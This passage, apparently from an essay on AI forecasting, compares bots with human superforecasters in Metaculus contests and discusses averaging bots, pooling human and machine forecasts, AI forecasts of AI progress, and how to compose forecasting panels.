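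100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

A gap of 0.26 points is therefore like the professionals giving the outcome 60.2% when the bots give it 60%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which is like 73% against 60%. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead. Metaculus had not yet published the spring results, in which the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points.

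The best individual forecasters are still mostly human. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both humans and bots, bots held five of the top ten places in August, de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, which makes one of the bots. He thinks bots' main advantage is that they can do a week's research in half an hour, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But they can't open some web pages, and they are sometimes overconfident or make mistakes with probability.

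### Choosing systems before averaging them

A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals, which is like giving the outcome 53% when the professionals give it 60%. The extra bots made the team much worse. Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which a few bad forecasts hardly affect, but the median is also weak when most of the bots are weak.

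Averaging helped when the bots were good. In the spring contest, the top bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. The select crowds of human forecasters showed the same pattern. Metaculus ranked the bots on questions the professionals did not answer, so it did not choose the team with hindsight.

Human panels on AI can't easily copy this method. The bots had 198 qualifying questions in spring, on subjects from elections to gasoline prices, while LEAP's experts have only a few resolved AI questions, whose answers tend to be correlated. The result supports choosing forecasters by their track records when those records are long, but it doesn't show that an organizer can identify the ten best AI experts today.

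Diversity matters as well as accuracy when choosing AI forecasters. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 113 questions from an earlier Metaculus contest. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from a model that their company, Mantic, had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

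Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that other models could replace them. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers picked the best team using the same questions they scored it on.

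An organizer should treat closely related systems as roughly one forecaster. Adding 100 runs of one system to a pool of 60 superforecasters would give that system most of the weight, although 100 runs contain little more information than five or ten. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that discussion between systems improves accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

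### Pools of people and machines

The clearest gain from combining human and machine forecasts comes from Bridgewater's system. On 322 prediction markets, each forecast on five dates, the system scored 0.126 and the market price, which reflects traders' views, scored 0.111 (lower is better). A pool that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, around 4% better than the market alone. Adding the system helped, even though it was less accurate than the market, because the two made different errors.

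A plain average of the system and the market would have scored about 0.107, so the exact weight hardly mattered. This estimate uses the formula for the squared error of a mean, and the three scores imply that the two forecasts were typically about 21 percentage points apart.

On an easier set of 76 questions, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. Pooling them gave 0.079, worse than the system alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) similarly found that, in a contest to predict how new ventures would perform, a combination of the best human and the best model did worse than the model alone. But nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best, so an organizer might still have done better with a pool.

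People can also consult a system before making their own forecasts. The survey of the field describes an experiment in which an AI assistant made people more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. The experiment does not show that these people forecast better than a good system could alone. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), 14 three-person teams used a language model and 12 did not. The main finding was that the participants' own abilities mattered more than which model they had, but this is only suggestive because there were so few teams.

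Good Judgment argues for "Superforecasters plus AI" and keeps people involved in all its work for clients. Its main argument is that machines rely on the past, so people are still needed when data are scarce and conditions are changing. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and only matched them. Good Judgment says Superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions.

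That is a reasonable case for keeping people on a panel, but the evidence is thin. The test covered only about a dozen decisions. In September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance when the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but their Brier score was less than 0.01 better than a forecast of 92% would have received. The company also sells superforecasters' forecasts, and it describes its comparisons with language models as a small sample.

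### Systems that forecast their own field

There are few results on how well AI systems forecast questions about AI. One comes from a competition to predict how AI systems will do on unseen benchmarks. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that language models correctly picked the higher-scoring of two named systems for 77% to 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse with newer systems. Out-of-date knowledge may not be the main reason, since a statistical formula that used no language model lost about as much accuracy. Ranking existing systems is much easier than forecasting how good next year's systems will be.

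AI systems, like people, seem to underestimate the speed of AI progress. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September. Combining the human and AI forecasts would not have corrected this error.

The systems may share the error because they read the same news, market prices and human forecasts as everyone else. They may also learn the same habits. For example, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is bad advice for forecasting AI benchmarks, though nobody has shown that it caused the low forecasts. An organizer could easily test this by running a system with and without the instruction.

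### Conditional and long-range questions

Panels often divide a long-range forecast into conditional steps, such as the chance of an epidemic if AI acquires certain capabilities. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

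Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy without causing it. A system could try to correct for this by forecasting every combination of the relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. The institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. It is unclear how well the results will carry over to the real world.

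Like people, AI forecasting systems have little track record on long-range questions, because the contests mostly score questions that resolve within months. Matching superforecasters on those questions is weak evidence of how well the systems can forecast AI's effects in 2040.

### Which human contributions become scarce

Nobody has tested how cheap AI forecasts change the best makeup of a human panel, so what follows is inference. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. By contrast, the makers of the most successful bots in Metaculus's fall 2025 contest spent about $1.40 per question. An organizer can therefore start with an AI forecast that already uses base rates and public news, and another generalist who works from the same sources will add less than they would have without it.

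People with unpublished knowledge should still add a lot. An employee of an AI company may have seen how a new model did in training, and a virologist may know at which step novices usually fail. Confidentiality may prevent some of them from explaining their forecasts. The organizer should collect their estimates before showing them the AI forecast. Panelists may also consult AI on their own, as De Neufville says top forecasters already do. If most of a panel uses the same system, the panelists will share its mistakes.

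Good question design may also matter more. An accurate forecast of a badly worded question can still mislead users. For the Millennium Prize Problems, the organizer could ask separately whether AI will produce a correct proof by 2027 and whether the Clay Institute will have recognized it by then. Asking both questions takes more of a human panel's time, but a second AI forecast costs very little.
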